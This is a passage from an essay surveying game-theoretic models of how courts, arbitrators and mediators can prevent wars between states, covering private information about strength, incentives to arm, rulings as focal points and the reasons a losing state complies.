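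An adjudicator therefore needs evidence of military strength that a weak side cannot fake, such as an inspection of its forces or, as some now propose, a simulation run by AI systems. Courts do not normally look for this. A colonial map may show which state owns a valley, but it is poor evidence of which could capture it. If legal merit is unrelated to strength, going to court is another lottery, and a lottery with known odds could not bridge the disagreement between A and B. A court could reveal the result of a war without one being fought only if its verdicts favored the side with the stronger army, which few people would want.

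A procedure that did measure strength would also have a practical problem, because some strengths lose their value once the opponent knows about them. In *Long Wars*, Baliga and Sjöström note that rebels who could prove their strength may still prefer to keep it secret. If they revealed where their money came from, for example, the government could block those sources. Similarly, Friedman and Wittman point out that a plaintiff who revealed that the judge was biased in her favor would soon face a different judge. Confidential reports to a third party might help, but if an apparently weak state wins a large award, its opponent will still start looking for the reason.

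The procedure must also verify the parties' claims. Friedman and Wittman consider having a computer work out a fair settlement from the litigants' demands and offers, but a plaintiff who expected the computer to average the two figures would demand an infinite sum. States would have the same reason to exaggerate their missile stocks.

Even if the measurements are reliable, a side with bargaining power may prefer the threat of war. In the earlier example, A's demand of 0.9 was worth 0.75 to it because a weak B would accept almost anything to avoid fighting. Suppose a refusal now leads to the accurate 0.02 procedure instead of war. A weak B can expect 0.18 from refusing, so A can demand only 0.82 from it, which is worth 0.71 to A on average. A would prefer the procedure to a certain war but would not want to give up the threat of war before bargaining.

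Agreeing to adjudication can also reveal how strong a state is. Mastro and Siegel (2023) find that when a state opens negotiations, its opponent becomes more likely to think the state cannot keep fighting, and may therefore escalate. Agreeing to a test of strength could instead make a state look strong. Slantchev expects strong states to want more transparency and weaker ones to resist it, because uncertainty makes opponents treat weak states too generously. If A fears that B is strong and offers it half the prize, a weak B would get 0.5 from the offer but only 0.18 from an accurate test, so it would want to refuse the test. A strong B would expect 0.58 from the test and want to take it. A can then treat refusal as a sign of weakness, unless B has a believable reason for secrecy.

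### When the law is what they disagree about

A court is much better placed when the disagreement is about the law or the facts behind it. Two states may be unsure where a treaty puts the border or whose patrol crossed it first, and each may hold documents the other hasn't seen. A judge can examine the evidence and answer the question, whereas a war would only show who could hold the land. This is the situation in Friedman and Wittman's model, where a trial combines what the two litigants separately know.

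The answer can prevent a war only if it also affects what the sides expect from fighting or want from the dispute. Suppose allies will help whichever state has the law on its side, giving it a 70 percent chance of winning. Each state is 90 percent sure that its own claim is valid, so each puts its chance of winning at 0.66. If each state's losses from fighting are 0.1, both demand at least 0.56, and they cannot settle.

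A court can now resolve the military disagreement by answering the legal question. If it finds for A, and the allies accept the finding, both sides know that A's chance of winning a war is 0.7. They can then settle on any share for A between 0.6 and 0.8. If they expect to divide the prize 70 to 30 in favor of whichever state wins in court, and the case costs each of them 0.02, each values going to court at 0.64 beforehand, compared with 0.56 for war. The loser will accept 0.3 because it could expect only 0.2 from fighting. But if the court awards the winner the whole prize, the loser will do better by fighting unless defying the court carries a penalty of at least 0.2.

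## Mediators who cannot enforce, compared with arbitrators who can

A third party who must rely on the two sides' own reports of their strength may be unable to rule out war, but can still make it less likely. How much less likely depends on the rules of the procedure, and economists call the choice of such rules mechanism design. The designer looks for rules under which each side does best by reporting its strength truthfully and accepting the result.

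Two states can haggle, threaten, send envoys or walk out in any order, so the number of possible procedures is endless. The economist Roger Myerson's revelation principle makes it unnecessary to check each one. Under it, the parties could reach any negotiated result by reporting privately to a third party whose rules give neither of them a reason to lie. So showing that no procedure with honest reports can keep the peace is enough to show that no form of bargaining can.

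### The best an arbitrator can do

Bester and Wärneryd (2006), in *Conflict and the Social Contract*, apply this method to an arbitrator who can enforce awards. Two sides dispute a prize worth 1, war would destroy part of it, and each side knows only its own strength. Either side may refuse arbitration and fight, but if both agree to it, the arbitrator hears their reports and enforces the award.

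That outcome sometimes has to be war. An arbitrator who always imposed peace could not give strong sides more than weak ones, so she might as well ignore the reports and award fixed shares. But those shares must satisfy each side even when it is as strong as it could be.

Most of this section uses the same invented example. Each side has an even chance of being strong or weak. A strong side beats a weak one 80 percent of the time, equally strong sides have even odds, and war destroys a fifth of a prize worth 1. War is then worth 0.64 to a strong side facing a weak one and 0.4 to a strong side facing another strong one. A strong side that doesn't know its opponent's strength expects 0.52 from war. To guarantee peace, fixed shares would have to give each side 0.52, which adds up to more than the whole prize. Guaranteed peace would be possible if war destroyed at least 23 percent of the prize.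 If war destroyed more than half, an equal split would keep the peace whatever the odds of winning.

Peace is easier to arrange when both sides are more likely to be strong. If the chance of strength in the example rises from 50 to 60 percent, a strong side expects slightly less than 0.5 from war, because its opponent is probably strong too, and both sides will accept an equal split. Bester and Wärneryd connect this to the Roman writer Vegetius, who advised those who want peace to prepare for war. Greater uncertainty about strength usually makes peace harder to arrange, and so does a less destructive war. As the destruction shrinks toward zero, the chance of war in the example rises to at least 75 percent under any arbitrator.

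With a fifth of the prize at stake, the arbitrator's best plan is to split the prize equally if both sides report that they are weak. If only one reports that it is strong, it gets 0.597 of the prize and the other gets 0.403. If both report that they are strong, the arbitrator splits the prize equally three times in seven and otherwise lets them fight. War therefore breaks out in one dispute in seven.

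An honest weak side expects 0.451 under this plan. If it claims to be strong, it gets 0.597 against a weak opponent, but against a strong one it risks a war that is worth only 0.16 to it. Lying also yields 0.451 on average, so a weak side has no reason to lie. A strong side expects 0.52, the same as it would get by refusing arbitration. If war were any less likely when both sides claim to be strong, weak sides would gain by lying.

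### How a mediator gets the same result

This plan fails if nobody can enforce it. A strong side that receives 0.597 learns from the award that its opponent is weak. It could now expect 0.64 from war, so it would reject the ruling, even though it was willing to enter arbitration when it did not know whom it faced.

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, show that a mediator can get around this problem. The mediator hears each side's report in private, then either recommends a division or quits, in which case the sides fight. Either side can also reject the recommendation and fight. The mediator's plan must therefore ensure that neither side can gain by lying, even if it then rejects the recommendation. Each side must also prefer every recommendation it might receive to war, given what that recommendation reveals about its opponent.

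When both sides are weak or both are strong, the mediator does what the arbitrator does. When one is strong and the other weak, she recommends 0.64 for the strong side about 69 percent of the time and an equal split the other 31 percent. A strong side that hears 0.64 knows its opponent is weak, but it can do no better by fighting. A strong side that hears 0.5 can't tell whether its opponent is weak, because the mediator also recommends 0.5 to two strong sides. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the opponent is weak is 5 in 12. War is then worth 5/12 of 0.64 plus 7/12 of 0.4, which equals 0.5, so the strong side accepts.

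On average, a strong side facing a weak one gets 0.597, which is what the arbitrator would have awarded. The weak side's average is also unchanged, so it has the same reason to be honest, and war still breaks out in one dispute in seven. Hörner and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds throughout their model. The power to enforce awards adds nothing if the mediator can keep a strong side from learning that its opponent is weak.

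### When private meetings beat direct talks

Without a mediator, each side hears whatever the other reveals. If a weak side admits its weakness, a strong opponent will insist on 0.64. This makes honesty less attractive to the weak side, and only a higher risk of war between sides that both claim to be strong can deter it from lying. In the example, direct talks can settle only 3 in 17 disputes between strong sides, compared with 3 in 7 under a mediator. The overall chance of war with direct talks is 20.6 percent. If the two sides reveal nothing, their best option is an uneven split that satisfies one of them even when it is strong. The other fights whenever it is strong, so the chance of war is 50 percent.

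The general result depends on two quantities. Let h be the chance that a side is strong, w a strong side's chance of beating a weak one, and d the fraction of the prize that war destroys. The odds that an opponent is strong are r = h/(1 − h). A strong side's temptation to fight is

g = (w(1 − d) − 1/2) / (d/2),

which is its gain from fighting a weak side instead of splitting equally, divided by its loss from fighting a strong one. In the example, r is 1 and g is 1.4.

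When r is at least g, strong opponents are common enough that an equal split always prevents war. When r is between g/2 and g, a mediator does better than direct talks. She can settle a fraction (2r − g)/(r(g − r + 1)) of disputes between strong sides, while direct talks can settle (2r − g)/(r(g + 2)) of them if g is at least 1. When r is below g/2, strong sides always fight each other and sometimes fight weak ones. If g is at least 1 in this case, direct talks do as well as a mediator, who gains nothing from secrecy because her best plan never offers a strong side less than it could win from a weak one.

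The mediator also has an advantage whenever g is below 1 and an equal split won't keep the peace, but for a different reason. A strong side could pretend to be weak, then accept a small share if its opponent turns out to be strong and attack if its opponent is weak. To deter this, the mediator sometimes recommends an unequal split to two weak sides. The pretender then can't tell from the offer of a small share which kind of opponent it faces.

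These are the chances of war from the paper's formulas when war destroys a fifth of the prize:

| Chance a side is strong (h) | Strong side's chance against a weak one (w) | War with a mediator or arbitrator | War with direct talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 6.9% | 9.3% |
| 30% | 80% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| 50% | 80% | 14.3% | 20.6% |
| 55% | 80% | 8.3% | 22.6% |
| 60% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The comparison assumes a single meeting at which both sides speak at the same time. Hörner and colleagues tried some richer forms of direct talks and the mediator still did better, but they acknowledge that no theorem rules out very long conversations doing better.

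Mediators hold private meetings of this kind in shuttle diplomacy, which Henry Kissinger made popular in the Middle East in the 1970s. They could not do so in trade disputes at the World Trade Organization, which requires the parties to communicate openly.

By contrast, Fey and Ramsay (2010) prove in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute* that two sides can achieve without a mediator anything they could achieve with one who only carries information. The published version also tests this on efforts to manage disputes between 1937 and 1985, and the data support the prediction that mediators with no information of their own have no effect.

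The two theories differ in what the sides are hiding. In Fey and Ramsay's model, a side's secret is how much war would cost it. That secret doesn't affect its opponent's prospects in war, so the mediator gains nothing by concealing it. In Hörner and colleagues' model, the secret is military strength, which directly affects what the opponent can expect from fighting. The historical test still raises doubts about the second theory, since many real disputes presumably involve hidden strength. Perhaps few mediators have used the careful randomizing the theory calls for.

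A mediator might also help in ways that neither model includes. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) studies parties who don't yet know how much a settlement is worth to them. The mediator goes back and forth between them, helping each work this out in private, and they always reach an efficient settlement, which a single round of mediation cannot ensure.

### What the equivalence leaves out

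The arbitrator in these models can enforce an award but, unlike a domestic court, cannot compel anyone to appear before her. If she could, she would order an equal split in every case and there would be no war. A strong side would get less than the 0.52 it expects from fighting, but it could not refuse. The mediator does as well as an arbitrator whom either side can refuse, but a court that can compel attendance does better than both.

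The mediator must also be willing to give up. In the example, she has to abandon four in seven disputes between strong sides, although both sides would prefer an equal split to the war that follows. Once she leaves, each side can infer that the other is strong too, so both know that war is worth 0.4 to each of them and that each could get half the prize by settling. But if they did settle, the threat of war would no longer deter weak sides from pretending to be strong.

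Hörner and colleagues accept that mediators who cannot commit to quitting may be no more useful than direct talks. An arbitrator who always had to impose peace would be even less useful, because strong sides would expect no more than half the prize from her and would refuse to take part. A mediator at least leaves the sides free to reject her proposals, so some risk of war remains.

Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, interviewed Gianluca Esposito, a Council of Europe official who had worked on mediations connected with the Bosnian war. He confirmed that mediators see the importance of a credible threat to leave if the parties persist with excessive demands. One interview is weak evidence, and threatening to leave a negotiation is easier than leaving when people will die as a result. But the theory allows for a small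 chance that the mediator won't quit or that the sides will resume talks without her, because she can compensate by planning to quit more often.

The proof also assumes only two levels of strength, and two sides with the same chance of being strong. Bester and Wärneryd's results suggest that the number of levels matters. They computed the best arbitration plan for an example with four equally likely levels, in which war again destroys a fifth of the prize. Two sides at the second-lowest level always fight. If one of them is instead at the second-highest level, they fight 59 percent of the time, and if it is at the top level, 35 percent. Because the pattern is so irregular, a mediator may not always be able to copy the arbitrator's plan by disguising who is weak.

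The mediator in the model is neutral, knows only what the sides tell her, and has no money or troops to offer. A government such as the United States rarely fits that description. Hörner and colleagues reply that single states made up less than a third of the mediators in one large set of international crises.

### What any peaceful procedure must satisfy

Bester and Wärneryd let each side decide whether to take part before it knows the outcome. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), let either side reject an agreement at any stage, using whatever it has learned during the talks. This condition is stricter and suits states better. Fey and Ramsay then ask what must be true of every procedure that meets it.

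When the costs of war are the only secret, some procedures can still prevent war every time. Any procedure that does so gives a side the same payoff whatever its costs. If a procedure carries some risk of war, a side with lower costs does at least as well as one with higher costs and is at least as likely to end up fighting.

If each side's strength is secret and the losses from war are small enough, no procedure can rule out war, whether it uses mediators, conferences or any sequence of offers. This includes a court whose rulings nobody enforces, unless the court has its own evidence about each side's strength.

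An outsider with money can avoid the problem. In the example, two strong sides would each need 0.52, or 1.04 in total. If a third country or international organization added 0.04 to the prize, it could offer each side 0.52 regardless of strength. The offer would reveal nothing, and even a strong side would accept it. The 0.04 subsidy is more than the 0.029 of the prize that war destroys on average under the mediator's plan, but it would prevent every war without anyone having to walk away.

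### The effect on arming

These comparisons all treat each side's strength as fixed. But states choose how much to arm, and may choose differently if they expect someone to help them avoid war. Meirowitz and colleagues add an earlier stage to the model, in which each side secretly decides whether to pay for the weapons that would make it strong. The risk of war discourages arming, so an institution that reduces this risk could make disputes more dangerous.

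Suppose that in the running example a side can become strong by arming, at a cost of 0.09. Without talks, each side announces a demand. Strong sides demand 0.64 and weak ones 0.36, and they split any surplus equally, so they fight only when both are strong. If half of all sides arm, a strong side expects 0.52 and a weak one 0.43. The difference equals the cost of arming, so neither choice is better. Both sides are strong in 25 percent of disputes, and these end in war.

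Suppose direct talks allow one in ten disputes between strong sides to end peacefully. If half of all sides still armed, the chance of war would fall to 22.5 percent. But the talks benefit only strong sides, so more sides arm. Arming stops being worthwhile only when 55.6 percent of sides are strong, and the chance of war is then 27.8 percent, higher than it was without the talks.

A mediator, by contrast, leads fewer sides to arm because she makes being weak more attractive. Under mediation, a strong side can expect only as much as it would get from war, but a weak side can expect more than it would get without a mediator, because strong opponents sometimes accept an equal split.

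| Arming costs 0.09 | Sides that arm | Disputes that end in war | Combined payoff after arming costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 50.0% | 25.0% | 0.860 |
| Direct talks that settle a tenth of disputes between strong sides | 55.6% | 27.8% | 0.844 |
| Mediator | 44.4% | 16.7% | 0.887 |

The mediator achieves this even though she arrives after the sides have armed and aims only to settle the dispute in front of her. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that an institution designed to discourage arming could do no better, unless it had money to spend or its own information about the sides. An arbitrator using the best plan described earlier would give a strong side the same payoff as the mediator does, and likewise a weak side, so the incentives to arm would be the same.

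The finding that direct talks cause more war is less robust. It requires an intermediate cost of arming, between about 0.082 and 0.099 of the prize in this example. It also depends on how the sides would bargain without talks. In the model, they already avoid most wars by making cautious demands, so direct talks have less room to improve the outcome.

The argument also requires that states arm in secret. If neither side expected war, neither would spend money on weapons, and either could then gain by secretly arming. No procedure in the model can therefore eliminate both weapons and war. Weapons could deter an attack only if the other side could see them, and Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether inspections would lead states to arm less or more.

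## Verdicts as focal points

Two states can know each other's strength exactly and still fail to settle. In the earlier example, where A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, both sides would rather accept any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.75 of the prize than fight, but they may disagree about which one. If A refuses to take less than 0.7 and B refuses to take less than 0.5, each expecting the other to yield, they go to war, although either would have done better by giving in.

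Myerson showed that neither side gains by disobeying a mediator if it expects the other side to obey, but this leaves open why it should expect that. *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (McAdams, 2000) answers that the mediator's proposal acts as a focal point, an outcome that parties settle on because each expects the other to expect it.

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), partly through informal experiments. He asked people in New Haven where and when they would meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a time or place. Over half chose Grand Central Station and almost all chose noon. When he asked people to try to name the same positive number as a partner, 40 percent picked 1.

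Focal points also matter when interests conflict. In another of Schelling's experiments, one person had lost $16 and another had found it. Each had to write down the amount they insisted on, and both would get nothing if they failed to agree. Just before they wrote, a mediator suggested $11 for the loser and $5 for the finder. Every subject accepted. Schelling thought mediators often succeed more because of "a kind of resignation" on both sides than because their proposals are fair.

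### How a ruling selects the outcome

McAdams models many disputes as a Hawk/Dove game, in which each side either insists on its claim (Hawk) or yields (Dove). Suppose A and B both claim an empty valley worth 1, and each must decide whether to send troops before it knows what the other will do. If both send troops, they fight a war with even odds that costs each of them 1.5, so each expects 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. These are McAdams's payoffs, halved to make the prize worth 1, with A's payoff first:

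| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| A insists | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |

The game has two equilibria in which each side makes a definite choice and neither could gain by changing only its own. In one, A insists and B yields, and in the other the roles are reversed. If both insist, either would do better by yielding, and if both yield, either could take the whole valley by insisting.

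The payoffs favor neither of these outcomes over the other, so the sides may act unpredictably. If each insists one time in three, yielding is worth 2/3 × 0.5 = 1/3 and insisting is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so neither side can gain by changing. In this mixed equilibrium, they fight one time in nine. More generally, when the odds are even and war costs each side c, with c above 0.5, each insists with probability 1/(2c) and they fight with probability 1/(4c²).

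Now suppose a court publicly awards the valley to A. If B thinks there is a 90 percent chance that A will send troops, B's expected payoff is −0.8 from sending its own and 0.05 from yielding. B therefore yields, and A sends its troops because it expects B to yield. The ruling settles the dispute even if neither side respects the court or fears punishment. McAdams compares the judge to a bystander who steps into a traffic jam and waves one car through, and the other driver stops because he expects the first one to go.

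If the court is equally likely to favor either side, each expects 1/2 from a ruling, compared with 1/3 without one. Both sides will agree to a free court only if A's chance of winning there is between 1/3 and 2/3. Game theorists call an arrangement in which both sides act on a shared signal, here the ruling, a correlated equilibrium. *The Expressive Power of Adjudication*, a later article, combines this idea with focal points to explain why disputants comply.

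The ruling has to change the winner's expectations as well as the loser's. B should yield if it thinks A is more than one-third likely to insist, but A should insist only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to yield. If each side lost 5 in a war instead of 1.5, B would yield at a 10 percent chance that A would insist, but A would need to be 90 percent sure that B would yield before sending troops. When war is very destructive, A's fear that B will resist can therefore be as much of an obstacle to enforcing the ruling as B's refusal to yield.

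A focal point can also end a standoff. In *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, Myerson imagines two people claiming $20 lying on the ground between them. Each minute of arguing costs each of them $1, and whoever leaves first gives up the $20 to the other. In the equilibrium where both behave the same way, they argue for almost ten minutes on average, and their expected losses cancel out the value of the prize. If both expected the same person to give up, that person would leave immediately.

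### Conventions and their gaps

States often comply with the International Court of Justice although, unlike a domestic court, it cannot impose sanctions. Ginsburg and McAdams (2004), in *Adjudicating in Anarchy*, begin their explanation with disputes that never reach a court. They argue that many territorial conflicts are Hawk/Dove games, because the land is worth little compared with the losses from fighting over it, and that states learn conventions to avoid fighting. Under one such convention, the first state to possess a territory insists on keeping it and others yield.

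The economist Robert Sugden had shown how such a convention could develop without a government. Suppose many strangers repeatedly meet in pairs to play the game above. If they see no difference between their roles, they settle into the pattern of yielding two-thirds of the time. Once they notice that one player already possesses the prize, this pattern becomes unstable. If challengers happen to yield slightly more than two-thirds of the time, possessors do better by always insisting. Challengers then do better by always yielding, and the fights stop. A player who is the possessor half the time now averages 1/2 per game instead of 1/3.

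The convention fails when the sides disagree about who the possessor is. One state may have mapped the valley first while the other's herders graze there every summer. If each believes it is the possessor, both insist and they fight. Ginsburg and McAdams distinguish ambiguity about the convention (does grazing count as possession?) from ambiguity about the facts (whose herders came first?).

When the convention is unclear, a court can choose one interpretation and make it focal without persuading the loser that it is better. When the facts are unclear, the ruling can also change what the loser believes. Suppose B is 80 percent sure that its herders came first, and a court that is right 90 percent of the time finds that A's did. By Bayes' rule, B should now be only 31 percent sure that its own came first, so it yields under the convention. If the court were right only 70 percent of the time,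 B would still be 63 percent sure, and the ruling could make B yield only by leading it to expect A to insist.

McAdams gives medieval Iceland as an example. For several centuries its courts issued judgments that no official enforced, and winners had to rely on their relatives to carry them out. McAdams argues that a judgment led everyone to expect the winner to use force if necessary, so the loser tended to yield. But a historical account by William Miller, which McAdams cites, suggests that the loser also yielded because the judgment made it easier for the winner to gather allies and for the loser's allies to stay away. The judgment therefore changed who would win a fight as well as what people expected, which makes Iceland weaker evidence for a purely focal effect.

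### When a ruling has no effect

A focal point can only select among equilibria that already exist. In another of Myerson's examples, the members of a group each write down a name without consulting one another, and all get paid if they all write the same one. If a stranger puts a crown on one member's head, they may well all write that person's name. But if each member instead earns $100 every time anyone writes that member's name, everyone will write their own name, and the crown will have no effect.

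The same applies to a verdict that awards everything to one side. If the damage from war over the valley were only 0.3 for each side, the loser of the verdict would rather fight than get nothing, even if it were certain that the winner would insist. McAdams accepts this limit. He writes that the game is no longer Hawk/Dove for an unusually fierce fighter, and that only sanctions will stop such a fighter.

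A ruling on a smaller question may still work in such cases. In the earlier dispute, war is worth 0.45 to A and 0.25 to B. Suppose A claims the land up to a river, which would give it 0.7 of the prize, while B wants the border at a ridge, which would leave A with 0.5. If both insist on the strip between the two lines, they go to war over the whole prize. If both give way, they divide the strip equally. Each side would rather accept the other's line than fight, so this is a Hawk/Dove game even though each would fight before it gave up everything. In the mixed equilibrium, each side insists with probability 2/3, and the chance of war is 44 percent. A court could prevent the war by awarding the strip to either side, because both sides would obey either award without sanctions.

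Both sides must also pay attention to the same court. Suppose one tribunal awards the valley to A and another awards it to B. If each side expects the ruling in its own favor to prevail, both send troops, and the chance of war rises from one in nine to certainty. McAdams argues that one of many conflicting messages has little effect unless its source stands out. That source may be a government or, where governments disagree, a single preacher. States have no single government above them, but they can make one tribunal stand out by choosing it together.

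A biased judge is less of a problem for this theory than for most accounts of courts. Schelling observed that the white line dividing a road can be well off center before drivers on the narrow side gain by ignoring it. But if the judge always rules for A, B learns nothing about the facts from the ruling. B also has no reason to consent to a hearing, since B would get nothing from one and can expect 1/3 without it.

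B could also announce beforehand that it will ignore any ruling against it. If A thinks there is more than a one-third chance that B means this, A should hold back even after winning in court. B has an incentive to make the threat whether or not it is sincere, so A may not believe it. McAdams argues that when two sides make opposing threats, the side that insists on the focal outcome is more credible. That favors the winner in court, but not if B's troops already occupy the valley, because possession is then focal too. McAdams concedes that an announcement without sanctions may not displace an established convention. For example, if everyone already drives on the right, telling them to drive on the left will probably change nothing. But he argues that a new rule can still make people doubt that others will behave as before.

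Some legal obligations do not require states to coordinate. For example, a government that mistreats its own citizens does not need to guess whether another state will yield. In *A Theory of Expressive International Law*, Geisinger and Stein (2007) instead explain compliance with human rights treaties by states' desire for the esteem of others.

### Judges compared with maps, equal splits and coins

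Disputants can find many focal points without a judge. An old provincial boundary is easy to consult, but it is useful only if both sides' maps show it in the same place. An equal split is even more obvious and can compete with a third party's proposal. McAdams describes an experiment by John Van Huyck and colleagues in which pairs could coordinate on payoffs of 7 and 3, 5 each, or 3 and 7. When the experimenter kept recommending the same unequal outcome, more than half of the players ignored him and chose the equal one. When his recommendations alternated between favoring one side and the other, all the players eventually followed them.

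But a much stronger state will reject an equal split for the same reason it would refuse a fair coin toss. A judge can propose a division that both sides prefer to war, if the law allows it.

A coin toss is a more serious alternative to a verdict, because it is cheap and selects an outcome just as clearly. McAdams objects that it would encourage false claims. A state that knows it has no claim to the valley would normally yield and get nothing. If its neighbor settled disputes by tossing a coin, the state could pretend to have a claim and get an even chance of winning. Possessors would soon suspect most challengers of bluffing and refuse to toss.

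A court that investigates the facts makes bluffing less attractive. If it is right 90 percent of the time, a false claim is worth only 0.1 before legal costs, so legal costs above 0.1 would deter bluffing. If a case costs each side 0.02, the court must be right more than 98 percent of the time to deter it. An imperfect court therefore still attracts some false claims, but far fewer than a coin toss would.

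Legal reasons also connect the ruling to facts that both sides can recognize, even when those facts do not affect the payoffs. Myerson asks why a passenger pays a taxi driver after getting out, when a pedestrian would refuse the same driver's demand for money. The ride is over, and a fight would be equally damaging in both cases. The passenger pays because everyone expects the driver to insist on payment from someone who has taken a ride. A judge's reasons, unlike a coin toss, can create similar expectations for later disputes. If a court explains that summer grazing does not amount to possession, other states with seasonal herders can predict which side will insist on its claim.

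### Objections to the theory

When there are only two possible outcomes, naming one also makes the other stand out as the one not named, so it is unclear why rational players should follow the announcement instead of doing the opposite. McAdams replies that if a spinner visible to both players landed on blue, most people would choose blue, whatever the logical explanation. McAdams and Nadler, in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, found such an effect in a Hawk/Dove experiment even when a random device chose the message. This is a reasonable answer for human beings, but it makes the theory depend on shared habits as well as rationality.

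Another objection is that courts work mainly because governments enforce their rulings. In a review of McAdams's later book on the subject, the economist Eric Rasmusen concludes that coercion seems to dominate law, though a considerable part of law serves other purposes, including coordination. McAdams predicts only that some people will comply without sanctions, and he expects this compliance to fall short of what would be best for society. He does not claim that focal points matter more than sanctions.

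McAdams points out that asking for a judge may suggest that a side doubts its own claim, which encourages its opponent to insist without waiting for a ruling. Both sides may therefore avoid asking, even if both would obey the ruling. The problem is more serious for states. Domestic law removes it by letting one party force the other into court, but states can do something similar only if they agree to a court's jurisdiction before they know which disputes will arise.

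## What makes a loser obey when there is no sovereign

A focal point alone cannot make a state accept less than it expects to gain by fighting. In the earlier dispute, A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war that would cost each side 0.15, so it expects 0.45 from fighting. A will obey an award of 0.35 only if rejecting it brings a defiance cost, s, of at least 0.1.

Only losses caused by the defiance itself count toward s. If war would close A's ports whether or not a court had ruled, the lost trade is already part of the cost of war. But if foreign buyers avoid A because it broke its word, that loss counts toward s.

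### Reputation, trade and allies

If a state defies a ruling, others may refuse to go to court with it again. Suppose A and B expect more disputes like this one, and will fight over all of them if either side defies a verdict now. Adjudication saves each side 0.13 per dispute, and defiance would forfeit that saving in every later dispute. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a new dispute each year, and both sides discount the future by 5 percent a year, the lost savings are worth just under 0.25 today, which is not quite enough to make even B, the weaker side, accept a total loss. If the chance is one in five, they are worth 0.49, which is enough to make either side accept a total loss.

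The calculation assumes that later disputes will be as valuable as this one. If this prize is worth ten times as much as any later one, the lost savings are only a tenth as large relative to the prize. Reputation therefore gives the loser the least reason to obey in the disputes most likely to cause a major war. Other states may also distrust a defiant loser only in similar disputes. If A refuses to give up its capital, they may still trust it to obey a ruling about fishing rights.

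Trade gives states another reason to obey. Davis and Morse (2018), in *Protecting Trade By Legalizing Political Disputes*, argue that uncertainty from political disputes can depress trade, and that states go to court partly to protect it. A state that went to court for this reason would defeat its own purpose by defying the ruling, because the dispute would remain open. But an open dispute also hurts the winner's exporters, so the loser may hope the winner will tolerate the defiance to keep trade going.

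A state that loses allies is less likely to win a war. If A lost enough support by defying a ruling to lower its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.4, war would be worth 0.25 to A instead of 0.45, which has the same effect as a penalty of 0.2 for defiance. But an ally that depends on A for its own defense may not abandon A over a ruling in someone else's dispute.

### Punishment by outsiders

States with no stake in the dispute could punish the loser for defying the court, for example by refusing to trade with it. They would all benefit if losers obeyed rulings more reliably, but punishing a loser also hurts the state that does it, so each would prefer to leave it to the others. The harm is especially great when the loser is powerful enough to retaliate.

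A guarantor can avoid this problem by promising in advance that it will itself impose the punishment. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, describe how the counts of Champagne did this for loans at their fairs, which were the center of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. The countess of Flanders and Hainaut borrowed a large sum there in 1221 on the condition that the count would ban her lands' merchants from the fairs if she failed to repay. A few years later, Sienese merchants refused to lend an abbey 3,000 livres until the count guaranteed the loan.

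The count could credibly guarantee these loans because he controlled access to a market that the borrower's subjects needed. He also had reason to keep his word, because the fairs brought him large revenues and lenders would not return if his guarantees were worthless. But shutting the borrower's subjects out would have cost him some of that revenue. A guarantor of a settlement between great powers would need to threaten a much greater loss and be willing to bear part of it. A guarantor strong enough to coerce both powers would be close to a sovereign.

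### Leaders who can blame the court

A leader may refuse a concession that would be good for the country because he would lose his job by making it. Powell models a state with two factions, in which the faction in power controls most of the resources and decides whether to fight. Suppose it keeps 80 percent and gives its rival 20 percent. It has a 90 percent chance of staying in power if it wins a war, but only a 50 percent chance if it accepts a compromise. If the state loses the war, both factions get nothing.

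Suppose also that A has a 60 percent chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the prize. If A acted as a single agent, it would accept 0.48 of the prize, and B would concede up to 0.68. But A's leaders would demand at least 0.71 to make up for the risk to their position, so there would be a war. If they could blame a court for the concession, and this raised their chance of staying in power after it to 70 percent, they would accept 0.57. A court could then keep the peace by awarding A between 0.57 and 0.68.

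The excuse has limits. Even if accepting the ruling were no more dangerous to the leaders than winning a war, they would still reject an award below 0.48. Their opponents can also attack them for going to court. Tumonis (2013), in *Adjudication Fallacies*, adds that courts tend to declare a winner and a loser and often do little to help the loser save face. In 1977 Argentina lost an arbitration with Chile over islands in the Beagle Channel and declared the award void within months.

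### A judge with records but no force

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) contains the best-known model of a court without police. The model draws on the law merchant, a body of commercial law that private judges applied to traders in medieval Europe. A merchant could deliver poor goods and leave before anyone noticed, and a judge in one town had little power over a merchant from another.

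In the model, two traders who are honest with each other earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, which amounts to not trading, each earns nothing. Anyone who trades only once therefore does best by cheating.

If every trader knew what every other had done, they would not need a judge. Honest traders could punish a cheat even if he had cheated someone else, and could then punish any trader who failed to take part. With α at 7 and β at 6, this works if each trader gives his next trade at least 86 percent as much weight as his current one. But merchants in a large market cannot observe one another's deals. In the model's extreme version of this problem, no two traders ever meet twice and none knows anything about a new partner, so everyone cheats.

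Adding a judge changes each transaction as follows:

1. Before trading, each party can pay Q to ask the judge whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. The parties trade, and each chooses whether to cheat.
3. A victim can complain at a cost of C, but only if he made the inquiry beforehand.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards the victim damages of J.
5. The cheat can pay, which costs him f(J), or refuse. f(J) is at least J, because some value may be lost in the transfer.
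6. The judge permanently records any refusal.

Traders will not deal honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment, so refusing to pay ends a merchant's career. Milgrom and colleagues show that honest trade can continue on these terms if

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)],

where δ is the weight a trader gives to his next trade relative to the current one. The left side is the value of all his future trades after paying for inquiries. If the judgment cost more than that, a cheat would rather leave the market than pay it. The judgment must also cost the cheat at least α − 1, his gain from cheating, and give the victim at least C, since otherwise the victim would not complain.

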